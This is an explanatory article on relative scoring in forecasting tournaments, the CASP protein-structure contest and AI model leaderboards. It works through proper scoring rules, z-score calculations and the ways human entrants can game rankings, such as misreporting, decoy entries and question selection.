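# Scores that depend on the other entrants: how relative scoring works in forecasting tournaments and AI rankings, and how it is gamed

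## How a score can depend on the other entrants

Relative scoring means grading an entrant in a contest, whether a person, a team or an AI system, partly by what the field did. The field is the set of entrants the organizer compares it with. Grading on a curve is a familiar example. A raw score, such as the number of correct answers on an exam, depends only on the entrant's own output and the right answer. Many forecasting tournaments use relative scores, as do a long-running contest in protein structure prediction and several prominent leaderboards for language models.

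Under a relative score, an entrant can rise or fall without doing anything differently, because another entrant joined, left or did badly. Organizers sometimes want this, but it also lets entrants improve their rank in ways that have little to do with skill at the task.

### One set of results, scored four ways

In this example, four entrants each complete two tasks, marked from 0 to 100. Task 1 is hard, and the entrants' scores vary widely. Everyone does fairly well on Task 2, which is easy. The last four columns are averages over the two tasks.

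| Entrant | Task 1 | Task 2 | Difference from field's average | Z-score | Rank | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 76 | +11 | +0.15 | 2.5 | 50% |
| B | 28 | 90 | −3 | +0.32 | 2.5 | 50% |
| C | 36 | 84 | −2 | −0.05 | 2 | 67% |
| D | 30 | 82 | −6 | −0.42 | 3 | 33% |

The field averages 41 on task 1 and 83 on task 2. A finished 29 points above the average on task 1 and 7 below it on task 2, or +11 per task on average. A z-score divides each difference by the field's standard deviation on that task, which measures how spread out the scores are (17 on task 1 and 5 on task 2). A's 29 points on task 1 become 1.71 and B's 7 points above the average on task 2 become 1.40, so B gets almost as much credit for a lead a quarter of the size. Rank is finishing position. The win rate is the share of the other entrants that an entrant outscored, and C beat two of its three rivals on each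 task. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, note that averaging win rates produces the same ranking as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule that awards points by position.

A wins on points, B wins on z-scores, and C wins on rank and win rate. All of these results are calculated correctly. The difference from the average counts a point the same on either task. Z-scores give the two tasks equal weight, however widely their scores spread. Ranks ignore the size of every lead, which helps C, who came first on neither task.

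The order would be A, C, B, D even without subtracting the field's average, because the organizer took the same number off everyone's score. The subtraction can change the order when entrants attempt different tasks.

### Why organizers use relative scores

Scoring entrants relative to one another is useful mostly because tasks differ in difficulty. A score of 76 is the worst in the field on task 2 but would have won task 1. According to *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023), forecasting researchers usually correct raw scores for the difficulty of the questions. Their methods range from z-scores to item response models, which estimate each question's difficulty and each forecaster's ability together.

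The problem gets worse if entrants answer different questions. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark for language models' forecasts, at first ranked models by their raw scores. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that this worked only while everyone forecast the same questions. A model released this year cannot forecast last year's events, so on a benchmark that runs for years, older and newer models inevitably answer different questions.

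Some tasks, such as writing a wedding speech, have no answer key. The arenas that rank language models therefore show users two anonymous replies, ask which they prefer, and turn the votes into ratings with a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) say arenas are attractive because they measure qualities that users care about and that might otherwise be difficult to capture. Peer prediction, which also needs no answer key, scores an answer by how well it matches or predicts the other entrants' answers.

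### Raw scores for forecasts, and when they reward honesty

Where entrants forecast probabilities, the relative score usually starts from one of three closely related raw scores. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.7 earns 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower is better. The quadratic score is one minus the Brier score, so the same forecast earns 0.91 or 0.51 and higher is better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, here −0.36 or −1.20, and again higher is better. (Sign conventions vary between authors, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, warn.)

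Brier published his score in 1950, and Waghmare and Ziegel credit him with being the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". Such a rule is now called strictly proper, meaning that forecasters maximize their expected score only by reporting their true probability. If another report can match the honest one's expected score but none can beat it, the rule is proper but not strictly proper.

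Some natural-looking scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting probabilities they don't believe. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a forecasting platform, gives the example of a score equal to the probability the forecaster gave to the correct outcome. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability 0.7 and reports q. She earns q with probability 0.7 and 1 − q with probability 0.3, which on average is 0.3 + 0.4q. This average is highest at q = 1, so she maximizes her expected score by claiming to be certain.

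Under the quadratic score her expected result is

0.7 × [1 − (1 − q)²] + 0.3 × [1 − q²] = 0.79 − (q − 0.7)².

The squared term is zero when q is 0.7 and positive otherwise, so her expected score is 0.79 if she reports her true belief and lower if she reports anything else. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) shows that, for any belief p, reporting q lowers the expected score by (p − q)².

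Here are her expected scores under four rules, still with a belief of 0.7:

| Report | Probability given to the outcome | One point for the right side of 50% | Quadratic | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.78 | −0.63 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.79 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.75 | −0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | −∞ |

The second rule, which only checks whether the forecast fell on the right side of 50%, is the standard example in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) of a rule that is proper but not strictly proper. Her honest forecast gets the best expected score, but so does any other forecast on the same side of 50%. The log score is strictly proper, like the quadratic, but much harsher at the extremes. By the arithmetic in the Metaculus FAQ, a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if she is right and loses 2.3 if she is wrong. Under the quadratic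 score, exaggerating from 0.7 to 0.9 worsens her expected score by only 0.04, so a fairly small reward for something other than accuracy can outweigh the loss.

A relative score can be strictly proper too. If the organizer subtracts the average score of the other forecasters, a forecaster's report can't change the amount subtracted, so reporting their true belief still maximizes their expected score. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) rely on this fact in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* and point out that dividing by the sum of everyone's scores instead removes the incentive to report honestly, because the sum may depend on how the event turns out.

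Dividing by the standard deviation, as a z-score does, causes the same problem. Suppose two rivals forecast 0.9 and 0.7. If the event happens, their quadratic scores are 0.99 and 0.91, a gap of 0.08. If it doesn't, they score 0.19 and 0.51, a gap of 0.32. Dividing by the spread of the rivals' scores therefore makes each point count four times as much when the event happens as when it doesn't. Our forecaster with a belief of 0.7 then does best by reporting about 0.90, because the two outcomes are weighted 2.8 to 0.3 instead of 0.7 to 0.3.

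### A high score or first place

All of this assumes that entrants want a high expected score. Many want to win instead, and a rule that encourages honest reporting when entrants want a high expected score can fail badly when they want to win.

Witkowski and colleagues give an example in which a forecaster can improve her chance of winning by misreporting her belief. Two forecasters predict one event, and the better score takes the only prize. The first believes the event has probability 0.8, and the second believes 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she believes has a 20% chance. If she reports 0.95 instead, she wins if the event happens, which raises her chance of winning to 80%, although her expected quadratic score falls from 0.84 to about 0.82.

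A rule is incentive-compatible if honest behaviour is each entrant's best choice, given what the entrant wants. The quadratic score is incentive-compatible for forecasters who earn money for each point, but not for those who care only about coming first.

Forecasters gain less from distorting their forecasts in a longer tournament, because luck has less effect on the ranking. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a forecaster who knew the exact probabilities competing against 30 opponents under the scoring rule Metaculus used at the time. In a tournament of five questions, she finished in the top three 13.5% of the time with honest forecasts and 17.3% of the time when she distorted two of them. With about ten questions, distorting any single forecast helped much less.

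### Four ways to game a score

Besides misreporting, as in those examples, an entrant can game a contest by choosing which questions to answer. An honest forecast on an event of probability p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is worst when p is 50%. Sempere and Lawsen conclude that a forecaster whose average Brier score is 0.16 should skip every question whose probability lies between 20% and 80%, even if she knows that probability exactly. If she is scored against the crowd instead, skipping questions can still help her, but to get the best average she should now skip those on which the crowd is already about right.

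Collusion means that entrants coordinate their outputs to raise their joint result. Relative scoring creates an incentive to collude because when one entrant does worse, the others' scores rise. Metaculus's relative scores, for example, always add up to zero on any given question. If D in the first table had deliberately scored 0 on task 1, the field's average would have fallen by 7.5 points, and A, B and C would each have gained 7.5 points relative to that average. This would be worthwhile for D if it shared a prize with A.

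An entrant without allies can still change the ranking through strategic entry, which means choosing which entries to submit and how many. Sempere and Lawsen describe a forecaster who opens puppet accounts and has them forecast badly on the questions she answers, which improves her score relative to the crowd. Everyone else who answered those questions benefits too, so this works best on questions that few others answer. The extra entries can also be good ones. A clone is an entry identical or nearly identical to another, and Hays and colleagues give the example of a developer who submits several similar snapshots from a single training run.

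### Irrelevant alternatives

A ranking satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives if the order of A and B does not change when C enters or leaves. Rankings by average raw score have this property, but rankings by z-score or win rate do not.

Adding an entrant to the first table can reorder the others, even though their own marks stay the same. Suppose a fifth entrant, E, joins with 50 on task 1 and 70 on task 2. E loses to A on both tasks and finishes well behind the leaders. But E's low mark on task 2 lowers the average there and widens the spread, so A's deficit on that task shrinks from 1.40 standard deviations to 0.64. A used to trail B on average z-score but now leads by 0.55 to 0.23. On win rate, E's arrival draws A level with C at 62.5%. A clone of E would then put A ahead of C, 70% to 60%, which gives A's owner a reason to submit E twice.

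Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, call this manoeuvre strategic nomination and demonstrate it on public voting data from a language model leaderboard. The same effect can occur without anyone intending it. Gordienko and colleagues ranked language models by their average position on accuracy, speed and length of output, separately for each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge. They found that in 44 subjects, adding one model could reverse the order of others already ranked.

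The name comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow, whose condition was slightly different. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains, Arrow kept the list of alternatives fixed and required the collective order of any two to depend only on how the voters rank those two. But he illustrated the condition with a candidate who dies after the polls close, which sounds more like the version about entrants joining or leaving, and scholars have argued since about whether he confused the two. Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of more than two alternatives can satisfy his condition together with a few others that seem just as modest. An organizer who uses only ranks therefore cannot expect to solve the problem with a better formula. Average raw scores avoid it because they use the size of each lead, which Arrow's framework leaves out.

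But scoring by rank can make it harder to rig a benchmark by training on its tasks. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to include in a model's training data to put that model in first place. On a suite of 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median was 22 tasks under average win rate and 13 under the plain average of scores. The calculation holds the list of competing models fixed, so it doesn't cover developers who add extra models to the list.

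*The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025), a benchmark of realistic tasks for AI models, uses both relative and absolute scores. The z-scores in its analysis make the gap between its top two models easy to see (0.50 against 0.28). It describes them as unsuitable for a leaderboard because they change with the set of models included.

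## Protein structure prediction: z-scores in the CASP contest

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) is a contest, held every two years since 1994, to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Determining that shape by experiment is slow, so biologists would like to compute it from the amino acid sequence alone.

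CASP's organizers collect structures that laboratories have solved, or are about to solve, but have not made public. They release only the sequences. Entrants, which CASP calls groups, submit up to five predicted structures for each target, and independent assessors compare these with the experimental result. According to the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17* (2026), over 100 groups submitted more than 120,000 structures for the 2024 round, CASP16.

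The best-known raw score is GDT_TS. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* explains that it is calculated by taking one carbon atom from each amino acid, finding the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place, and averaging the four percentages. Some proteins are much harder to predict than others, and assessors also use several other measures with different units, so they convert all the scores to z-scores before adding them up.

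### From predicted structures to a ranking

The Protein Structure Prediction Center's *TS Analysis*, the results table for single protein chains in CASP16, sets out the procedure for each target:

1. Calculate a z-score for every group from the raw scores.
2. Remove the outliers, meaning groups with z-scores below −2.
3. Recalculate the z-scores using the mean and standard deviation of the groups that remain.
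4. Raise any z-score below a floor, either −2 or 0, to the floor.

A group's total is the sum of its scores over all targets. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the assessors' paper on the single-chain category, describes the same steps, with a floor of −2 and a score of −2 for a missing prediction. *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16* explains that outliers are removed because very poor predictions would otherwise skew everyone else's z-scores.

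Yuan and colleagues did this for nine measures and took a weighted sum. Setting any one weight to zero barely changed the ranking. MolProbity checks whether a structure is physically plausible, but a plausible structure can still be wrong. The winners often did rather badly on MolProbity, so giving it a much larger weight would have changed the ranking a lot.

Ranking groups by the sum of their z-scores, rather than the average, also affects who wins. In the Prediction Center's table, which uses GDT_TS alone, the group with the best average z-score (0.68) attempted only one of the 74 protein segments. The overall winner averaged 0.49 over all 74.

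### A floor of −2 or 0

Assessors have disagreed about where to set the floor. *Evaluation of the template-based modeling in CASP12* (Kryshtafovych, Monastyrskyy and colleagues, 2018) set it at 0 so as not to punish groups for trying novel strategies. Yuan and colleagues tried both 0 and −2 and preferred −2, which separated the groups better. They argue that consistency is worth rewarding because most groups now get most targets right.

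The floor changes which risks are worth taking. Suppose a group can submit a safe structure with a z-score of 0, or a bold one that is equally likely to get +1 or −1. With a floor of −2, both have an expected score of 0. With a floor of 0, the bold structure's expected score rises to +0.5, because a −1 counts as 0. Skipping a target then scores the same as a below-average attempt. If the floor is −2 and a missing prediction also gets −2, even a terrible structure scores at least as well as no prediction.

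This made a large difference to some groups in CASP16. The Wallner group attempted all 74 segments, generating very many candidate structures with AlphaFold, DeepMind's AI system for structure prediction. The group came 6th of 110 with a floor of 0 and 28th with a floor of −2. On one viral protein that nearly everyone got wrong, four of its five structures resembled the experimental one.

For protein complexes, the choice of floor decided who came first. The Protein Structure Prediction Center's *Multimer Predictions Analysis* ranks the group kozakovvajda 1st with a floor of 0 and 11th with a floor of −2. With the lower floor, the group lost 6 points for skipping three of the 37 targets. Without that penalty, its total would have been 15.42, just ahead of the winner, KiharaLab, with 15.36. Kozakovvajda also used a different method from most of the field, based on docking proteins together,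 according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, so it was arguably the sort of entrant that the floor of 0 was meant to protect. Kryshtafovych and colleagues had found that their rankings changed little between versions of the z-score, but that evidently doesn't hold in every round.

### How one bad entry can change the winner

Among entrants who attempt the same targets, dividing by the standard deviation (SD) is the step in the z-score calculation that can change the ranking. A 10-point lead on a target becomes a z-score lead of 10/SD, so each target has a weight of 1/SD, which depends on how widely the entrants' scores on that target vary.

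In the following example, A is better on target 1 and B is better on target 2, by the same amount. The decoy is an extra entry that A's owner submits to help A.

| Entrant | Target 1 | Target 2 | Total z-score without decoy | Total z-score with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 60 | 2.25 | 2.57 |
| B | 60 | 70 | 2.25 | 1.86 |
| C, D and E (each) | 50 | 50 | −1.50 | −0.82 |
| Decoy | 56 | 20 | | −1.96 |

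Without the decoy, both targets have a mean of 56 and a standard deviation of 8. A gets 14/8 = 1.75 on target 1 and 4/8 = 0.50 on target 2, B gets the reverse, and they tie with a total of 2.25 each.

The decoy scores the average on target 1, which narrows the standard deviation slightly, to 7.30. On target 2 its score of 20 widens the standard deviation to 15.28. A's 10-point lead over B on target 1 is now worth 1.37 and B's 10-point lead on target 2 only 0.65, so A wins by 0.71.

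Entering a plain copy of A would have backfired. A's score on target 1, its best target, is far from the average, so a second identical score would widen the spread and reduce that target's weight. B would then win by 1.97 to 1.75.

#### Why the cut at −2 misses the decoy

CASP's procedure removes entries with z-scores below −2, but the decoy's z-score on target 2 is −1.96. The decoy stays in because its own score increases the standard deviation used to calculate its z-score.

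There is a limit to how extreme any z-score can be. Suppose one entrant in a field of n is a distance d from the mean. Deviations from the mean always add up to zero, so the other n − 1 entrants' deviations must add up to −d. Their squares have the smallest possible sum when the deviations are all equal, at −d/(n − 1) each, and that sum is d²/(n − 1). Adding the entrant's own d², the sum of squares for the whole field is at least

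d² + d²/(n − 1) = d² × n/(n − 1).

Dividing by n gives a variance of at least d²/(n − 1), so the standard deviation is at least d/√(n − 1). Therefore no z-score can be further from zero than √(n − 1). Many statistics packages divide the sum of squares by n − 1 instead of n, which makes the limit (n − 1)/√n.

With six entrants the limit is 2.24, or 2.04 with the other divisor, so a cut at −2 catches almost nothing. With five it catches nothing at all. In the example, the decoy could score as low as 17 on target 2 and still get through. At 16 it would be cut, and A's lead would shrink from 0.71 to 0.12. (Some lead would remain because the decoy's average score on target 1 still counts.)

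The cut works much better in a large field. The next table shows the most harm a single decoy can do if its z-score is exactly −2, just high enough to avoid the cut.

| Field, including the decoy | Lowest possible z-score | Decoy at −2 multiplies the standard deviation by |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −2.24 | 2.04 |
| 15 | −3.74 | 1.14 |
| 110 | −10.44 | 1.01 |

The single-chain table in CASP16 had 110 groups, so one decoy could have changed a target's weight by only about 1%. Some of CASP's side tasks have far fewer groups. One, on judging the accuracy of the surfaces where proteins meet, had 15 eligible entrants.

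But the cut can miss decoys entered in groups, because a decoy's z-score depends on the decoys' share of the field. If the five entrants in the example became fifty, with ten at each set of marks, a single decoy scoring 20 on target 2 would have a z-score of −3.77 and be removed. Ten such decoys would have −1.96 each, as before, and all would stay.

The floor doesn't help against decoy entries, because it limits how much a bad score can hurt the entrant that earned it, and the owner of a decoy doesn't care how the decoy ranks.

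### When most of the field uses AlphaFold

The largest recent lead in CASP came in the 2020 round, CASP14, when DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* reports that AlphaFold 2's z-scores summed to 244.0, against 92.1 for the runner-up, and averaged 2.65 per target, against 1.00. AlphaFold 2 was in fact far more accurate than the other entrants, and nearly two-thirds of its predictions were comparable in quality to experimental structures.

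In CASP16 the top three single-chain groups all came from the Yang lab, and the best of them averaged 0.49 in the GDT_TS table. That score does not show that they were worse than AlphaFold 2 was in 2020, when its rivals did not have AlphaFold. By 2024, most of the groups that described their methods were using AlphaFold 2, and nearly half were using AlphaFold 3. Yuan and colleagues found that nearly all groups could produce a good structure for most targets, and that at least one group predicted the overall fold correctly for every protein.

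When most entrants share a method, its accuracy becomes part of the field's mean, which the z-score subtracts. The scores then reflect how well each group used the method, plus luck. The Yang lab, for example, cut disordered regions out of the sequences before running AlphaFold on them, and this seems to have helped. Yuan and colleagues resampled the set of targets 1,000 times and found that the lab's lead was statistically significant. This is decent evidence that the lead wasn't just luck with the targets, but it doesn't show whether the lead mattered to a biologist.

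Dividing by a small standard deviation can make a trivial lead look large. Suppose 95 of 100 groups submit nearly the same AlphaFold structure and the other five score higher, all by the same margin. Those five get a z-score of √(95/5) = 4.36 whether they lead by 40 points or by 0.4, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the gap. The z-score then measures only how rare the better result is. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* acknowledges that z-scores highlight minor differences that help to rank the methods but may have little impact on their normal use.

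Z-scores also can't show whether the field is improving, since the average group gets about zero every time (before the cut and the floor). To compare CASP16 with the 2022 round, Yuan and colleagues used ColabFold, a public tool based on AlphaFold 2, as a baseline because it had stayed nearly the same. The best group's average on GDT_HA, a stricter version of GDT_TS, had risen from 71.6 to 77.4, but ColabFold's had also risen, from 64.7 to 72.2, so the targets had probably become easier. After matching targets of similar difficulty, they found no real progress, with the best structures averaging 80.8 in 2022 and 81.0 in 2024.

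Partly for this reason, the organizers of the 2026 round, CASP17, concentrated on problems where AI methods still do badly, such as immune complexes (for example, an antibody bound to its target). *CASP17 in numbers* (Protein Structure Prediction Center, 2026) listed 269 registered groups at one point during the season. The results came out around the conference in Rome at the end of November. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, 毛 and 杨 (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had come first in several tasks, including single chains and immune complexes. Their information came from the supercomputer center itself. They gave ranks without z-scores, so it is hard to tell how big the leads were. The team's system runs several prediction engines in parallel and selects among the structures they produce.

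### A ranking based on penalties

For one task in CASP16, the assessors replaced z-scores with a system of penalties. Entrants had to pick the best five structures for each target from a pool supplied by the organizers, usually 8,040 structures, all generated with AlphaFold 2. Fadini, Studer and Read (2025) explain in *Model Quality Assessment for CASP16* that they wanted to handle the "interdependence" of scores, meaning that the measures of quality overlap, not that entrants' scores depend on one another. If three measures capture roughly the same thing, adding them counts it three times.

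On each measure, they first added up the gaps between the entrant's five picks and the five best structures in the pool. They then combined these errors using the Mahalanobis distance, which discounts measures that tend to move together:

penalty = e Σ⁻¹ eᵀ

Here e is the list of the entrant's errors on the different measures, and Σ is the measures' covariance matrix, which records how strongly each varies with the others. If two measures each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is r, an entrant with an error of 1 on both gets a penalty of 2/(1 + r). The penalty is 2 if the measures are uncorrelated and 1.05 if their correlation is 0.9, so in the second case the two errors count as little more than one.

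Fadini and colleagues calculated Σ from the whole pool of structures, so at that stage no entrant could affect another's penalty. But they then rescaled the penalties on each target so that the best entrant got 0 and the worst got 1, which made each entrant's score depend on the others. This step is arguably easier to exploit than a z-score, because the worst entrant alone can set the scale and outliers are not excluded.

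If the marks in the decoy example are rescaled in the same way, the decoy decides the winner. Without it, A and B tie with a total penalty of 0.5 each. With it, the range on target 2 grows from 20 points to 50, which cuts A's penalty there from 0.5 to 0.2, and A wins with a total penalty of 0.2 against B's 0.5. An even worse decoy would help A more.

The choice of method seems to have mattered little. Fadini and colleagues also ranked the entrants by conventional z-scores, with a cut at −3, and got similar results. The top ten were close together, so the researchers highlighted only groups that stayed in the top five under every version of the analysis. This is a sensible precaution, although every version still compared the same entrants.

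### Has anyone gamed CASP this way?

No group is publicly known to have used decoys to manipulate CASP's z-scores. A decoy has to do badly on particular targets. The Yang lab's three entries did well, as did another team's MULTICOM series, which made up four of the top five groups for protein complexes in the main phase, so neither result is evidence of decoys. Many groups' use of AlphaFold isn't suspicious either, since it was the best method available to them.

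It would also be difficult, because the owner of the decoys would have to guess, before the answers are known, which targets a rival will beat the main entry on, and would need enough decoys to affect the z-scores in a field of a hundred or more.

CASP limits those extra entries. The Protein Structure Prediction Center's *Registration Instructions* for CASP17 generally allow the same people to register one regular group and one automated server. Anyone who wants more must write to the organizers with a reason, such as testing two conceptually different methods. The organizers can later disqualify additional groups if there is "no valid difference between them".

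Near-identical entries still occur. In the CASP16 task with 15 eligible entrants, the two top-ranked groups submitted exactly the same predictions. To compare that year's best three with the previous round's, Fadini and colleagues used the groups ranked first, third and fourth.

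## Good Judgment Open and Metaculus: scores relative to the crowd

CASP calculates z-scores by subtracting the field's mean and dividing by its spread. Good Judgment Open and Metaculus, two public platforms where people forecast events such as elections and wars, only do the subtraction. Most of the problems on these platforms have come from other parts of their rules.

### The two formulas

Good Judgment Open compares a forecaster with the crowd on each day of a question:

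relative Brier = (1/D) × Σ [(p_d − o)² − C_d]

Here p_d is her forecast on day d, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and C_d is the crowd's Brier score that day. The sum covers the days when she had a forecast in place, and D is the number of days from the question's opening to its resolution. A lower score is better.

Metaculus starts from log scores, and higher is better:

peer score = 100 × [ln p − the average of ln p_j over the other forecasters]

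Here p is the probability she gave to what happened. If three forecasters gave it 90%, 60% and 30%, their peer scores are +75.2, +14.4 and −89.6. Metaculus averages the score over the question's lifetime and counts any time before her first forecast as 0. A variant called the spot peer score uses only the forecasts standing at one moment.

### Subtracting is safe, dividing is not

Marc Kilgour and Yigal Gerchak proposed scoring forecasters against the average of the others in 2004. The earlier argument that this preserves honesty can be written in one line. Let S(q, o) be any strictly proper score for reporting q when the outcome is o, and let A(o) be the others' average score. A forecaster who believes p expects

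[p S(q, 1) + (1 − p) S(q, 0)] − [p A(1) + (1 − p) A(0)].

Her report q appears only in the first bracket, which is her expected raw score, so the same report maximizes both. (A group that pools its forecasts can still gain, but that takes more than one person.)

The subtraction also leaves the ranking alone if everyone answers the same questions. With n entrants whose raw scores add up to T, an entrant with raw score s gets

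s − (T − s)/(n − 1) = (n s − T)/(n − 1).

Since n and T are the same for everyone, a higher raw score always gives a higher relative score. Relative scoring multiplies the gap between two forecasters by n/(n − 1), which varies between questions when different people answer different ones. This doubles a lead on a question that only two people answered, but adds about 1% to a lead on a question with a hundred forecasters.

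Dividing each forecaster's score by the sum of everyone's scores can distort forecasts. For example, two forecasters might both believe an event has probability 0.8, with each receiving a share of a prize equal to her own quadratic score divided by the sum of both scores. The second forecaster honestly reports 0.8.

| First forecaster's report | Share if the event happens | Share if it doesn't | Expected share |
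|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.96/1.92 = 0.500 | 0.36/0.72 = 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.7 | 0.91/1.87 = 0.487 | 0.51/0.87 = 0.586 | 0.507 |

When the event doesn't happen, both scores are low, so each extra point earns a larger share of the prize. She therefore gains by hedging towards that outcome, and her best reply is almost exactly 0.70. If the other forecaster reasons the same way, the organizer receives two forecasts of about 0.70 from people who believe the probability is 0.80.

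Ratios are a common way to compare scores. A user commented on Good Judgment Open that a search for people with Brier scores below 0.8 times the median found 21 out of some 18,000. The Brier skill score is one minus the ratio of a forecaster's Brier score to a reference score. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* warns that it can become hugely negative when the reference score is close to zero. This matters less over a long record, but a ratio taken question by question would give forecasters a strong incentive to misreport their beliefs. If the crowd says 90%, its Brier score is 0.01 or 0.81 depending on the outcome, and a forecaster who believes 70% would get the best expected ratio by reporting 99.5%.

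Standardized Brier scores, which are z-scores of Brier scores, have a milder version of the same fault. Suppose the crowd's forecasts cluster around m. The spread of their Brier scores is roughly proportional to 1 − m if the event happens and to m if it doesn't. Dividing by that spread gives a simple approximate rule for a forecaster in a large field:

best odds to report = her own odds × the crowd's odds.

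If she and the crowd both put the probability at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, she should report odds of 16 to 1, about 94%. If they both put it at 10%, she should report about 1%. This kind of division rewards exaggeration, unlike dividing by the sum of scores, which rewarded hedging.

AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes research that correlated forecasters' traits with their standardized Brier scores. Standardizing scores afterward can't change what people forecast, but if the researchers standardize within each question, they will tend to rate a somewhat overconfident forecaster above an honest one with the same information.

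### Choosing questions and copying the crowd

Sempere and Lawsen's *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* grew out of Sempere's 2020 forum post, *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*. A developer at Cultivate Labs, which builds Good Judgment Open's software, replied to the criticisms under the name BenRoesch.

One criticism is that forecasters have an incentive, as described earlier, to skip questions on which the crowd is nearly right. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and a good forecaster knows for certain that it won't happen. Answering 0% would beat the crowd's Brier score by only 0.0025, while good forecasters, according to Sempere and Lawsen, tend to beat the crowd by 0.05 or more on average. Answering would therefore lower her average, even if the event is a nuclear war and the difference between 5% and 0% matters a great deal.

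BenRoesch thought this was mostly harmless, because a relative score encourages people to forecast where they can improve on the crowd. He also said that getting people to forecast at all was a much bigger problem. I think each side is right about a different version of the score.

When a platform ranks forecasters by their average score, they can rank higher by skipping questions where they would correct the crowd only slightly. CSET-Foretell, whose successor at RAND has since closed, added up the scores instead, so every improvement on the crowd's forecast raised a forecaster's total.

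Adding up scores can instead reward people for copying the crowd. Suppose two people forecast 0.6 and 0.9, and a third person with no opinion enters their average, 0.75. If the event happens, her Brier score is 0.0625 and theirs average 0.085. If it doesn't, hers is 0.5625 and theirs average 0.585. She beats their average by 0.0225 either way, which is the variance of their forecasts.

BenRoesch replied that copying is pointless because it earns the same score as not forecasting. That is true if the platform subtracts the median score, since someone who copies the median forecast then gets zero. An earlier Metaculus tournament page shows a bot that copied the median and scored zero. If the platform subtracts the average of everyone's scores, as the peer score does, copying usually earns a positive score. On Metaculus, the community prediction (a median that gives recent forecasts more weight)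 has an average peer score of 14.8, high enough to place in the site's top ten in every two-year period since 2016. Metaculus therefore hides the community prediction for the first part of many tournament questions.

### Keeping information from rivals

The proof that subtraction is safe assumes that one forecaster's report doesn't affect the others', but on an open platform it can. Suppose a forecaster says 90%, the crowd says 60%, and the event happens. Her Brier score is better than the crowd's by 0.15 a day. If she explains her reasons and the crowd moves to 80%, her lead falls to 0.03.

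Sempere and Lawsen found that the top ten forecasters on Metaculus commented on between 0.7% and 60% of the questions they forecast, with a median of 9%. This is weak evidence that competition discourages sharing, since writing comments takes time even when nobody is competing. But one top-ten forecaster told them that he or she had commented less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, after realizing that "it's better for me not to share".

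BenRoesch agreed that forecasters have a reason to withhold their evidence, but pointed out that their probabilities remain visible, so a misleading comment would clash with the forecast beside it. That should discourage lying, but it does little to stop forecasters from withholding evidence, and rivals can copy a visible forecast.

Sempere and Lawsen suggest a score that also rewards each forecaster for the accuracy of the crowd's combined forecast. It works only if the organizer pays forecasters directly for their scores, without knowing the total payout in advance. If the score instead determines shares of a fixed prize, helping a rival costs a forecaster money again.

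### When a question can end early

The most serious flaw they found was in how Good Judgment Open averaged scores over time. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question resolves as "no" after a year. A forecaster reports p for the first two weeks and zero afterwards. If the event happens, those two weeks are the question's whole life and count in full. If it doesn't, they are only 2/52 of it. Her expected Brier score is

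0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²,

which is lowest, and therefore best, at p = 0.74. She believes 10% and should report 74%. Subtracting the crowd's score doesn't help, because subtraction preserves bad incentives as faithfully as good ones.

Dividing by the question's scheduled length, even if it ends early, fixes this. Both terms are then multiplied by 2/52, and the best report is again 10%. Metaculus already did this. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had known about the problem since the original tournament, run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, where other participants voted against fixing it. It also said that the separate platform for its professional "superforecasters" had a proper scoring rule.

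Sempere and Lawsen show one question where forecasters may have exploited the flaw. It asked whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, and the crowd's probability started suspiciously high. They doubt that anyone exploited it on purpose, and one question isn't enough evidence to tell.

### Metaculus's squared prizes

Metaculus replaced its main scores in late 2023, promising a clearer system that better rewards skill (christian, 2023, *Metaculus Introduces New Forecast Scores, New Leaderboard & Medals*). In March 2024, Metaculus also changed how its tournaments pay out.

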